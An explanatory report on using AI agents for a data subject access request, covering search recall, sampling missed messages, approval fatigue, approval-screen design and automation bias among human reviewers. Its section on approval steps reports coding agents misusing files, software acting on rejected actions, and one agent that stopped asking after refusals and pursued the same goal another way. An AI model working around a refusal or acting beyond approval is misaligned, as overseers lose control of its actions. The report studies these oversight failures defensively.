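Searches written by language models can miss more than searches written by people, even though a model can suggest many more synonyms than a paralegal. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) compared the two for reviews that aim to find all the research on a question. Average recall was about 15 per cent lower for the models' searches. In an earlier study, the gap was 35 per cent on one collection and 60 per cent on another. The models in the 2025 comparison, such as GPT-4 and o1, are now old, and the gap may have narrowed further.

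*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) tested searches of internal company documents and found that keyword search returned a larger share of the right documents than vector search, which looks for text with a similar meaning. Even on questions designed to favour vector search, it found only 24.8 per cent of them. One likely reason is that the models behind vector search learn mostly from public text, which contains few of the codenames and abbreviations that people use at work. A phrase like "the situation downstairs" presents a similar problem, because its meaning depends on who sat where in the office.

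In *ScholarQuest* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol found 64.8 per cent of the relevant academic papers. That figure fell to 40.5 per cent when the request excluded some papers. Models may treat the description of an exclusion as search terms. A privacy manager who tells the agent to leave out messages about Helen Marsh in accounts should therefore check that it has not searched for them. Software can apply a fixed exclusion more reliably than a model can.

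A model can also read every document, so nobody has to predict which words the relevant ones contain. The law firm Redgrave tested this in June 2026 on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the results in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. An expert had read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 of them relevant. Measured against those judgements, the AI review had a recall (the share of relevant documents found) of 87.7 per cent (95 per cent range 77.9 to 94.2), compared with 64.4 per cent for a team of contract lawyers using an older kind of machine learning.

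Cormack and Grossman argue that these figures are not comparable, because the contract lawyers could reject documents that the older software had selected, while nobody filtered the AI's selection. Recall was 59.5 per cent for the AI and 64 per cent for the older software when the lawyers filtered both selections, and 88 and 97.2 per cent respectively when they filtered neither. Both tools did well when they covered the whole collection, and much of the difference came from people disagreeing about what was relevant.

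The AI's high recall came with a precision of only 28.6 per cent, so a reviewer would read about three and a half documents for each relevant one. Using the same approach for Prosser's request would also mean letting the agent read all 50,000 messages, which would intrude on her colleagues' correspondence in a way the firm's access grant is meant to limit.

### Queries that change after approval

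A fixed query runs the approved terms in the approved places, and anyone can repeat it later. An agent may instead write new queries based on the first results. The agent in *ScholarQuest* averaged 64 tool calls per request. If the privacy manager approved only the first query, he did not approve most of the search.

Rewording a query is often sensible. Blair and Maron found four other names for a device called "trap correction", learning each one from documents they had found using the previous name. An agent could find the phrase "the situation downstairs" in the same way, from a message that also names Prosser. But it might also drift from "the situation" to "complaint" and open other people's grievances.

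A long search can still miss much of the relevant material. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), agents looked for papers that could inspire new research. About half of the target papers never appeared in their search results, and the first search returned about two-thirds of those that did. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on questions that some answered correctly and others did not. The successful agents made 14 fewer searches on average and found more of the relevant material. The most likely explanation is that agents keep searching because they are failing, so a long list of queries should not reassure the privacy manager.

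Instead of approving every query, the firm can approve rules for the whole search. An upper limit restricts what the agent can search without asking. For example, it may try new terms in the months of the grievance but must ask before using them on earlier years. The search also needs a lower limit on what it covers, which is easier to forget. An agent that replaces "Helen" with "Helen AND grievance" reads less than the privacy manager allowed, so no access control will stop it, but it may miss hundreds of messages. The firm should have software run every approved term in every approved mailbox, whatever else the agent tries. Any proposal to drop or narrow a term should go back to the privacy manager.

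The rules should also cover when to stop searching. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) describes judging whether a search is complete as perhaps the most critical ability agents still need to develop. The firm could tell the agent to stop after ten queries in a row find no new relevant messages, and then test the result independently.

After the search, the privacy manager needs to see what the agent ran. If it gave a reason of up to 100 words for each of 64 queries, he could have to read 6,400 words. A shorter list would show only the queries that added messages, how many each one added, and any that the software blocked. His approval then applies to that set of queries. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* recommends considering a fresh test of an AI review whenever its instructions, the model or the documents change substantially. He should reopen an approved search after the same kinds of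 change, for instance if the IT department finds another year of chat messages.

### Sampling the messages that the search did not return

Suppose Prosser answers the privacy manager's question by limiting her request to her grievance. Of the 50,000 messages, 1,000 are now relevant, though nobody at the firm knows that number. A test search returns 1,200 messages. The specialist reads them and finds 600 relevant, so precision is 50 per cent. Recall is 60 per cent (600 of 1,000), but the firm cannot calculate it without knowing how many relevant messages are among the 48,800 the search did not return.

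It can estimate the number from a random sample. The specialist reads 1,500 of the 48,800 and finds 12 relevant ones, assuming for now that she labels every message correctly. The calculation is:

1. The share of the sample that is relevant is 12 ÷ 1,500, or 0.8 per cent. Lawyers call this the elusion rate.
2. Applied to all the unreturned messages, that rate gives 0.008 × 48,800, or about 390 missed messages.
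3. Estimated recall is 600 ÷ (600 + 390), or about 61 per cent.

A different random sample might have contained eight relevant messages or sixteen, so the 95 per cent range for the number of missed messages is roughly 200 to 680. That puts recall between about 47 and 75 per cent. A sample of 6,000 with the same share of relevant messages would narrow the recall range to about 54 to 68 per cent, but at one message a minute it would take 100 hours to read instead of 25.

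A small sample can make a search look more complete than it is. If the specialist read only 300 messages and found nothing relevant, the true rate of relevant messages could still be as high as about 1 per cent. The search could then have missed nearly 490 messages, and recall could be as low as 55 per cent.

The 12 messages can also help improve the search. If five of them mention "the situation downstairs", the privacy manager learns a phrase he could not have guessed. He can add it and run the search again. The specialist then needs a fresh sample to measure the new search, because a search adjusted to fit the first sample will do well on that sample.

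Specialists reviewing the results cannot recover relevant records that the search missed, so approval can cover completeness only after a test search and a sample of the records it did not return. The privacy manager can first approve the systems, people and dates to keep the test within limits, then approve the search terms after seeing both results.

The sample is also limited because it can reveal missing messages only in the collection it came from. HMRC could have sampled its compliance folder, found nothing missing and still not known whether the Valuation Office Agency held relevant messages. The privacy manager must still work out which places to search.

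The estimate also depends on correct labels. In the Redgrave study, the contract lawyers' software reported 100 per cent recall because a sample of the documents it had discarded contained nothing relevant. The expert's sample of the whole collection put recall at 64 per cent, because the lawyers had wrongly rejected many relevant documents. ACEDS therefore recommends sampling the accepted and rejected documents as well as the unread ones, and reports that American courts have ordered this in litigation against Uber and over insulin prices. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, advises claimants' lawyers, who benefit from such orders, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

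Losses at each stage also compound. If the search finds 60 per cent of the relevant messages and the later review keeps 90 per cent of those, Prosser receives 54 per cent of all the relevant messages.

### Cost and proportionality

A compliance manager could reasonably object that 25 hours is too long to spend checking a single search. A firm with 40 such requests a year would need 1,000 hours. The sample also intrudes on privacy, because nearly all of the 1,500 messages are colleagues' correspondence unrelated to Prosser's grievance. And the law requires only a reasonable search. The ICO now lists the volume of information among the factors to consider, and Slaughter and May expects this to help organisations defend a limited search (*ICO publishes new guidance on data subject access requests*).

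An American court recently accepted a similar argument. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) describes *Schulte v LinkedIn*, decided in July. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to select documents and then had an AI tool decide which were relevant. The claimants wanted the tool to read all the documents, and wanted estimates of what it had missed. The judge refused both requests. Running the tool on everything would have meant processing several terabytes of data, and the claimants had not shown that the search strings were deficient or identified a specific failing that would justify more disclosure. Peck, who as a judge approved an earlier generation of such tools in 2012, still considers estimates of missed documents important to a defensible review.

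The decision concerns litigation, where each side has lawyers who can challenge the other's search. Prosser would find it hard to show that a search was deficient when she has never seen the search terms. In *Ashley*, by contrast, the organisation had to prove that more effort would be disproportionate. A firm that doesn't know what its search missed will struggle to show that searching further would have brought little benefit.

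Proportionality also allows the firm to adjust the check to the request. A customer's request for the records in her loyalty account needs no sample, because the account number identifies every record. The firm has more reason to spend time on a sample for Prosser, who is in dispute with it and whose colleagues avoided using her name. It could start with 300 messages from the months of the grievance, which would take five hours. This sample would be more likely to reveal a missing nickname than 300 messages from all six years, though it would not measure recall for the whole archive.

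Software can reduce the work further. Cormack and Grossman trained a conventional ranking program on 2,000 documents that contract lawyers had already labelled. The program matched the AI tool's results. It took less than an hour to prepare and eight seconds to train and run. The firm could use the specialist's decisions on the 1,200 messages to rank the other 48,800, and have her read the top few hundred. Ranking finds missed messages faster than random sampling, but the firm still needs a random sample to estimate how many remain.

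AI can also save more time elsewhere than the check takes. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the AI review in the Redgrave study took one lawyer 18 hours, while the other review took 24 people 1,123 hours. The comparison leaves out the price of the software, which the vendor declined to give Cormack and Grossman in full. Even so, a firm that saves hundreds of hours by using an agent cannot easily argue that five or 25 hours is too long to spend finding out what the agent missed.

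If the firm still decides against a sample, the privacy manager should write down why before the search runs. The size of the archive would be a weak reason. It would be much better to record that the firm read every message from the grievance months and that a trial on the earlier years found no relevant messages without her name.

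## Do approval steps change what happens?

An approval step prevents a mistake only if the person notices the mistake and the software then follows the person's decision. Even a privacy manager who could recognise an inadequate search may approve one without reading it when busy, or reject it and learn later that the agent ran it anyway. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately, mostly with agents that write software or run everyday errands.

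### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

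Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. About 17 per cent rejected it early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, though people who clicked through 50 prompts may have been working faster from the start. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

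The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so adding a person to the automated check would have made almost no difference for commands of this kind.

A command that destroys data looks dangerous to anyone who reads it, so a classifier can learn to recognise it. The privacy manager's task is different because nothing in a list of search terms shows that a nickname is missing. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, whereas the privacy manager would have to explain a bad search. And Anthropic was studying its own product, which customers will leave running for longer if they trust the classifier. Even considerable bias would not account for a gap of 143 to 937, but the gap is little evidence about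 approvals that depend on knowing the firm.

Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of prompts to approve a single step, which suggests that they think harder about a whole piece of work than about one step. However, a rejection rate does not measure how many errors people catch. If users reject 30 of 1,000 prompts, those could be the only dangerous ones, or they could be harmless while every dangerous one goes through. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach. The difference in rejection rates is a reason to try fewer, larger approvals, but it does not prove that they work.

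### How people stop reading, or stop being asked

Practitioners describe the same decline in attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees blamed deadlines and the number and familiarity of the prompts. The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may overstate how careful they are.

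About three-quarters of them looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly all were more comfortable granting read-only access. That makes sense for someone protecting a codebase, but a privacy manager with the same habit would check read requests too lightly, because most of the intrusion on Prosser's colleagues happens when the agent reads their mail.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference. For example, after the privacy manager had approved 40 searches, the firm's agent might run the next one without asking, even though the manager may have been too busy to check the earlier ones properly.

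Many users eventually remove the approval step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files: 158 confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused demonstrated harm. The way users reviewed actions was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do, for example because it named a script without showing its contents. Some reports involved both.

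Public reports show that asking for approval too often can leave an organisation with no review at all. Anthropic's usage figures are consistent with this, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. The reports cannot show how often review works, because they leave out the cases where a person stopped something harmful.

Zhong and colleagues propose asking users for approval less often and showing them more of the agent's work when they are asked. Their file system keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them together. It interrupts the agent only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a read. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage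 in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. Prosser's package can wait in the agent's workspace in the same way, but before the agent opens any mailbox, the firm has to decide which ones it may read.

Approval without real review also happens in regulated work outside coding. Employers that used automated scoring for job applicants told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went forward. But the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at lower-ranked candidates' scores or answers. Some were "rubber-stamping" those scores, and others did not intervene at all.

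Reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself. In Yan's simulated day, people who had written rules saw fewer prompts than people who decided on every action. But they approved 67 per cent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, while those who decided on every action approved 40 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the first group's own rules determined which actions they saw. Still, if fatigue alone explained these approvals, the group with fewer prompts should have done better. What people see when they decide may matter as much as how often they have to decide.

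### Four versions of an approval screen

A request can look harmless because the reason to refuse it arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but an earlier step put raw invoice rows into the file.

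The researchers compared four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 proposals, six of which broke the user's instructions, making 960 decisions in all. Each screen in the table adds information to the one above it, except the last, which contains the same facts as the third.

| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time per decision |
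|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | The precise details of what the tool would do | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | The user's original instructions and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | The facts in the full log, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

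Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the evidence. The further drop from 32.5 to 24.2 per cent is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the estimated reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers took about twice as long with the statement of consequences as with the bare prompt, and found the work more demanding. That extra time and effort is practical for a few decisions, but hardly for hundreds a day.

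Half of the proposals in this study were bad, which would be rare in a workplace. If only ten in 1,000 were bad and reviewers with the last screen decided at the same rates, they would stop seven or eight of the ten but also refuse about 140 legitimate proposals. In practice, they would probably become less suspicious as they saw more good proposals, and refuse fewer bad and legitimate proposals alike.

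Hossain and colleagues built the last screen on four principles, which the firm could apply to the release of Prosser's package. Suppose the specialist has withheld an email written by the firm's lawyer, but the agent quoted it in an earlier summary. A prompt that showed only the summary's sensible title and Prosser's name as recipient would give the privacy manager no reason to refuse.

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the specialist's instruction to leave out the lawyer's email, so that the privacy manager does not have to remember it.
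- Bind the review to the exact action. The screen lists the files and the address from the system's own records instead of the agent's description, and the software checks them again if anything changes.
- Compose the consequence. One sentence connects the steps: "The attached summary draws on an email that the specialist withheld."
- Keep every claim checkable. The sentence links to the email and to the passage in the summary. If the software cannot tell where a passage came from, the screen reports that gap.

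The sentence about the lawyer's email is reliable only if the software correctly traces where each file came from. In a separate test without reviewers, the researchers' monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. A reviewer who trusts the summary may be less likely to look for something it leaves out. The sentence also did not reduce approvals when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such proposals with each of the last two screens.

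The same software could also block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this reduced runs with unauthorised effects from 52 of 120 to six, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. This supports the engineers' preference for automated checks wherever a rule can decide the case. Hossain and colleagues suggest that people should decide cases where the software lacks evidence.

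### Whether the software obeys

Suppose the privacy manager does notice a problem and clicks "reject". In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether rejected work then stops and approved work gets done. They ran the same tasks with approval and with rejection, and checked the resulting records instead of relying on the agent's account.

Three language models handled orders in a simulated shop, and each received 100 approvals and 100 rejections. None carried out a rejected action, although 100 rejections are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 3.7 per cent for any one model. The models left seven of the 300 approved tasks unfinished. In one case, the model cancelled one order and then asked again about another that the person had already approved. In another, which was not clearly a fault, the model found a price difference and asked the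 customer to confirm it.

The software around the models caused larger failures. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions in tests where work paused for a decision and then resumed. It recorded the approvals but did not put the approved steps back in the queue, and fixing its scheduling corrected every failure. It carried out none of the 672 rejected actions. In Google's Agent Development Kit, two approvals sent in a single reply led to only one action, in all three tasks and with every model. Both actions ran when the person sent the approvals separately.

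A lost approval can be serious in a search for records, even though nothing happens that the person did not allow. If the privacy manager approves nine mailboxes and the software searches only eight, the agent will still return thousands of messages. The specialist will review them without knowing that a mailbox is missing, and the log may show that the manager approved all nine.

Software can also act on an approval that no longer applies. In tests with another framework, Agno, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a set reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the software still made the transfer in all four test cases with each model. When the person instead withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, the withdrawn transfer went through before the software processed the new instruction, again in all four cases.

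Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting applications and automating tasks. Of the 59 workflows they could compare, four acted after the person chose "Reject". Three never checked the answer and sent a customer a reply, put a video in the production queue or published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path but recorded the item as approved. An auditor who only confirmed that each workflow contained an approval step would have passed all four.

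These rates do not show how often deployed systems fail, because the researchers selected tasks likely to expose faults, repeated many of the same cases and tested specific software versions, which developers can repair. But one such fault is enough to make an organisation's approval step useless, however attentive its reviewers are.

An agent can also comply with the literal terms of a rejection while pursuing the same goal another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. The researchers recommend that tools let people distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the privacy manager refuses a search of the finance director's mailbox, the refusal should make clear whether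 the agent may look for the same correspondence in someone else's.

### Approvals that expire

Several of these failures share a cause. The software stores the word "approved" without a reliable connection to what the person saw or to the conditions that made it acceptable. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose to check that connection immediately before any action that nobody can easily reverse. A separate program holds the login for the action, so the agent cannot act by itself. The program acts only if four conditions hold:

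1. The work passed through the required approval step on the route it actually took.
2. The approval applies to the version of the organisation's rules in force when the transaction began.
3. The content is identical to what the person approved, including any edits they made.
4. If the software is reusing an earlier decision, the circumstances match and it has created a new record. If a rule has replaced the person, the content has passed that rule's checks.

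The program compares the content using a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code, so the program can detect that a file has changed since approval without interpreting its content. The program can use each decision only once for a given transaction, so one approval cannot authorise a second release.

EU payment law already contains a simpler version of this idea. Under the rules in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code that authorises an online payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. A customer can approve several payments together, but the code then covers only their total and the named payees. A single approval can therefore cover a batch and still be strictly limited in what it authorises.

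Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of their design on records of past reviews of code, translations and writing suggestions. Stored content produced the expected hash in all 252,386 cases where it was available. This shows that organisations can keep and check such records, although doing so does not make a bad decision good. The test does not show that the whole design works in a live system.

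The same records show the risk of replacing reviewers with a rule too early. One rule let short, low-risk translations skip review if they passed automatic checks. People had edited about 63 per cent of the additional translations it would have let through. Some edits may have been stylistic, but the automatic checks did not test for awkward wording or misplaced phrases.

### Three approvals for Prosser's request

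The evidence favours asking for a few decisions on complete proposals. If the firm receives 40 requests like Prosser's each year and the agent asks for approval before each of 64 queries, the privacy manager will see 2,560 prompts. At just under a minute each, they would take him 40 hours. With three approvals per request, he will see only 120 prompts and could spend 20 minutes on each in the same total time.

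| Approval | What it covers | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Test search | The systems, people and dates | Prosser changes her request, or the IT department finds another relevant system |
| Full search | The exact terms, places and dates, with the test results he saw | Any of these changes, or the agent's access expires |
| Release | Every file, the covering letter and the address | Any of these changes, a relevant fact changes, or the working day ends |

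Routine steps within an approved plan need no further prompt. The agent can collect any proposals that go beyond the plan and present them together. The firm should also keep its present design, in which a person releases the package. When the person who approves the package also sends it, the agent cannot act on an old approval. The privacy manager still needs software to compare the hashes, because a file may have changed after the specialist checked it.

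A hash does not detect a change in the facts. Suppose a colleague agreed that Prosser could see his statement, then withdrew consent on the morning of the release. Every file would still match its hash. An approval that lasts only for the day limits this risk, and the screen can remind the privacy manager to check for new messages from anyone whose consent the firm relied on.

Before the firm uses the system, it should test whether its decisions take effect, using invented records:

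- Reject a search, then check the mail server's own records to confirm that none ran.
- Approve a search of nine mailboxes in a single reply and confirm that the server searched all nine.
- Withdraw an approval before the work starts and confirm that nothing happens.
- Approve a package, change one file and confirm that the software refuses to release it.

The IT department should repeat these tests after every update to the agent's software, because the faults that Deng and colleagues found were in particular versions. It should not accept the agent's own report as proof.

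Testing whether the privacy manager notices errors takes longer. *Human review*, part of the ICO's audit guidance, recommends manageable caseloads and a log of when and why reviewers override the AI. It also lists "mystery shopping" exercises as an option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful. With only 120 decisions a year, the firm's override log may contain too few errors to show much about whether the manager notices them. The firm can add practice cases like the proposed test on an old request.

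Even if the privacy manager caught the faults in all ten such cases, he could still be missing up to about one in four faults of that kind. If he caught 30 out of 30, he could still be missing up to about one in ten. The firm should spread the cases over several months and include some in the week before a deadline, when he is most likely to approve without reading.

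## Can specialists catch the agent's errors?

The specialist works only with what the search returned. If Prosser again limits her request to her grievance, the specialist will have 1,200 messages to review, which the agent has already labelled and marked for redaction.

### What the specialist decides

For each message, she has to decide whether it contains Prosser's personal data, whether it reveals information about someone else, whether legal privilege or another exemption applies, and whether the redactions are complete. The message alone is often not enough to answer these questions. For example, "Dispatch lost the Leeds order again" may be about Prosser if she was on that shift, but is about someone else if she was on leave, and the agent may not have the rota to check.

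What needs to be redacted depends on what Prosser already knows. She worked beside her colleague for years, so removing his name does not hide him if the next line mentions his hip operation. His name may also appear further down in a quoted reply, or in an attachment.

Privilege can be even harder to judge. The National Law Review's *Rethink Privilege Review from the Ground Up With Advanced AI* (2026) explains that people use nicknames, lawyers change firms, and staff summarise legal advice without naming the lawyer who gave it. Suppose a personnel officer wrote to Prosser's manager, "They think we're exposed on the overtime point." The message may be privileged if "they" are the firm's solicitors, but probably isn't if "they" are the payroll team. Epiq, which wrote the article, sells AI for this work but still says that people must make the privilege decisions.

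### The two forms of automation bias

Automation bias can lead a specialist to accept the agent's wrong output, which psychologists call an error of commission. For example, she might withhold an email to the firm's accountant because the agent marked it as legal advice. The bias can also lead her to miss a problem because the agent did not flag it, which is called an error of omission. This happens if the agent overlooks a colleague's diagnosis in a message and she releases the message after checking only the proposed redactions.

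Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found both kinds of error among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them. It also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, so a specialist handling three other requests at the same time is more likely to miss the agent's errors.

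Errors of omission take longer to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about AI-drafted legal documents. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it is real, but can find a missing precedent only by doing the research again. The specialist's search is easier, because any name the agent failed to redact is in the messages she has. But she must read each message in full to find it, which takes up much of the time the agent saved.

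Warning people about AI errors may help a little. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who were warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who were not. But the two groups' estimates of the error rate did not reliably differ, and noticing that a system makes errors is much easier than finding each one.

### Experiments with professionals

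A study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

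In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a colleague. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI. The mark was always wrong. The teachers could see which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the pupil deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

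When the suggested mark was too harsh and supposedly came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair one on average. The gap was 22 per cent larger when they thought the mark came from an AI. Most of the gap therefore appeared even without the AI label, perhaps because seeing any mark first influenced the teachers. The experiment cannot show how strong that influence was, because no group marked the same exercise without a suggestion. When the suggested mark was too generous, its supposed source made no reliable difference. Deference to the AI was greatest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, the kind of staff a firm might choose to supervise an agent.

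Professionals can also rely on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists did perform better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked. The firm might therefore help its specialist more by giving her the rota, a timeline of the grievance and a list of its lawyers than by refining the agent's confidence scores.

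*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to her work. In it, 66 law students checked debt-collection files, averaging about 55 pages, against a list of legal requirements. One group worked alone, and the other used an AI assistant that gave a verdict on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Those with the assistant were 5.6 per cent more accurate and 25.9 per cent faster.

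Much of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that students working alone caught 81 of 105 defects and those with the assistant caught 87. The assistant helped most with mismatches between the original claim and the judgment requested, where students using it caught 18 of 19 instead of 11. But students using it caught slightly fewer problems with debtors' addresses, 16 of 24 instead of 18. The numbers are small, and the researchers built the tool they tested.

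### Why confidence is a poor guide

In the last study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a new display raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. The 12 participants judged an agent's answers correctly 72.9 per cent of the time with the standard display and 77.1 per cent with the new one. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the standard one.

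The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. With the new display, participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was mistaken, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the increase. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

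A reviewer who does many checks may also be checking the wrong things. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's code, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks. Similarly, the specialist could open 300 messages and miss every one that the agent had wrongly excluded, because all 300 were marked for release.

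### How well people review without AI

The firm should compare the supervised agent's work with what a human team would realistically do. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) examined a document review for a merger investigation, in which 225 lawyers had worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. About two years later, two new teams of five labelled a random sample of 5,000 of the same documents.

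The original lawyers had marked 488 of the 5,000 documents as relevant. One new team agreed with them on 238 of these and the other on 263, so each rejected about half. The new teams also marked many more documents as relevant overall, 1,209 and 1,438. They still agreed with the original lawyers on 76 and 72 per cent of all documents, but mostly because so many were plainly irrelevant.

A more informative measure is overlap:

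Overlap = documents both reviewers call relevant ÷ documents at least one of them calls relevant

The figure for the first new team and the original lawyers is 238 ÷ 1,459, or 16 per cent. Cormack and Grossman calculated the same measure for the expert, the contract lawyers and the AI tool in the Redgrave study. They also report an earlier study in which one archivist judged the same documents twice.

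| Labels compared | Source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original lawyers and the first new team | Roitblat and colleagues | 16% |
| Original lawyers and the second new team | Roitblat and colleagues | 16% |
| The two new teams | Roitblat and colleagues | 28% |
| Expert and contract lawyers | Cormack and Grossman | 32% |
| Expert and AI, counting marginal documents as relevant | Cormack and Grossman | 28% |
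| Expert and AI, leaving marginal documents out | Cormack and Grossman | 42% |
| One archivist, on two occasions | Cormack and Grossman | 60% to 81% |

The AI's stricter labels matched the expert's better than the contract lawyers' labels did. But the expert could also make mistakes, and some of the disagreements were about documents that reasonable people could label either way. Before the firm counts the agent's errors, it should write down how to treat such documents so that it doesn't count a difference of opinion as a mistake.

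Language models have also outscored lawyers on the narrower task of deciding whether to approve or dispute legal invoices. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), experienced lawyers were the best human group, scoring 0.72 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but every model tested scored higher. Courts also make mistakes without AI. Worledge and colleagues audited 100 debt cases that a Californian court had already decided in the creditor's favour. They found 37 that should have been amended before the decision, four in which the creditor had asked for too much, and four that the court should have refused.

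A reviewer can still improve on a good model's answers. In the experiment with law students, students who used the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on four of the seven requirements, equally accurate on two and less accurate on one. They sometimes corrected the assistant's mistakes, even though students working without it were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement.

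### How Clayton Utz checked an AI review

Jones, Bourke and colleagues (2025), in *AI implementation 03*, describe how the Australian law firm Clayton Utz used AI for a court-ordered disclosure. The firm had five working days for a first review of 34,000 documents against ten issues. Lawyers first compared the AI's results with human review over several rounds, revised the AI's instructions and recorded which discrepancies they would accept. The AI then read all the documents in under five hours. At the firm's usual rate of 60 documents an hour, people would have needed about 567 hours.

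Before disclosure, lawyers checked every document the AI had marked relevant or borderline, with the AI's reasons on the screen. Staff reviewed by hand any documents the AI could not process. The firm checked the documents marked irrelevant through its earlier tests and a later analysis. Clayton Utz reports that the whole process took a quarter of the usual time and money.

The firm calls the results accurate and consistent but doesn't give error rates or say how many of the documents marked irrelevant anyone read. Prosser's former employer could run the same tests before its review, which would reveal a misunderstood instruction before it affected 1,200 messages. It would need a stronger check on the messages marked irrelevant, because a mistake there would deprive Prosser of data she has a right to see.

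### A test with planted errors

The firm can plant errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, to measure how many the specialist catches. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used this method on a research paper an agent had written. The researchers inserted errors, gave every reviewer the same altered paper and code, and asked them to find the errors within an hour.

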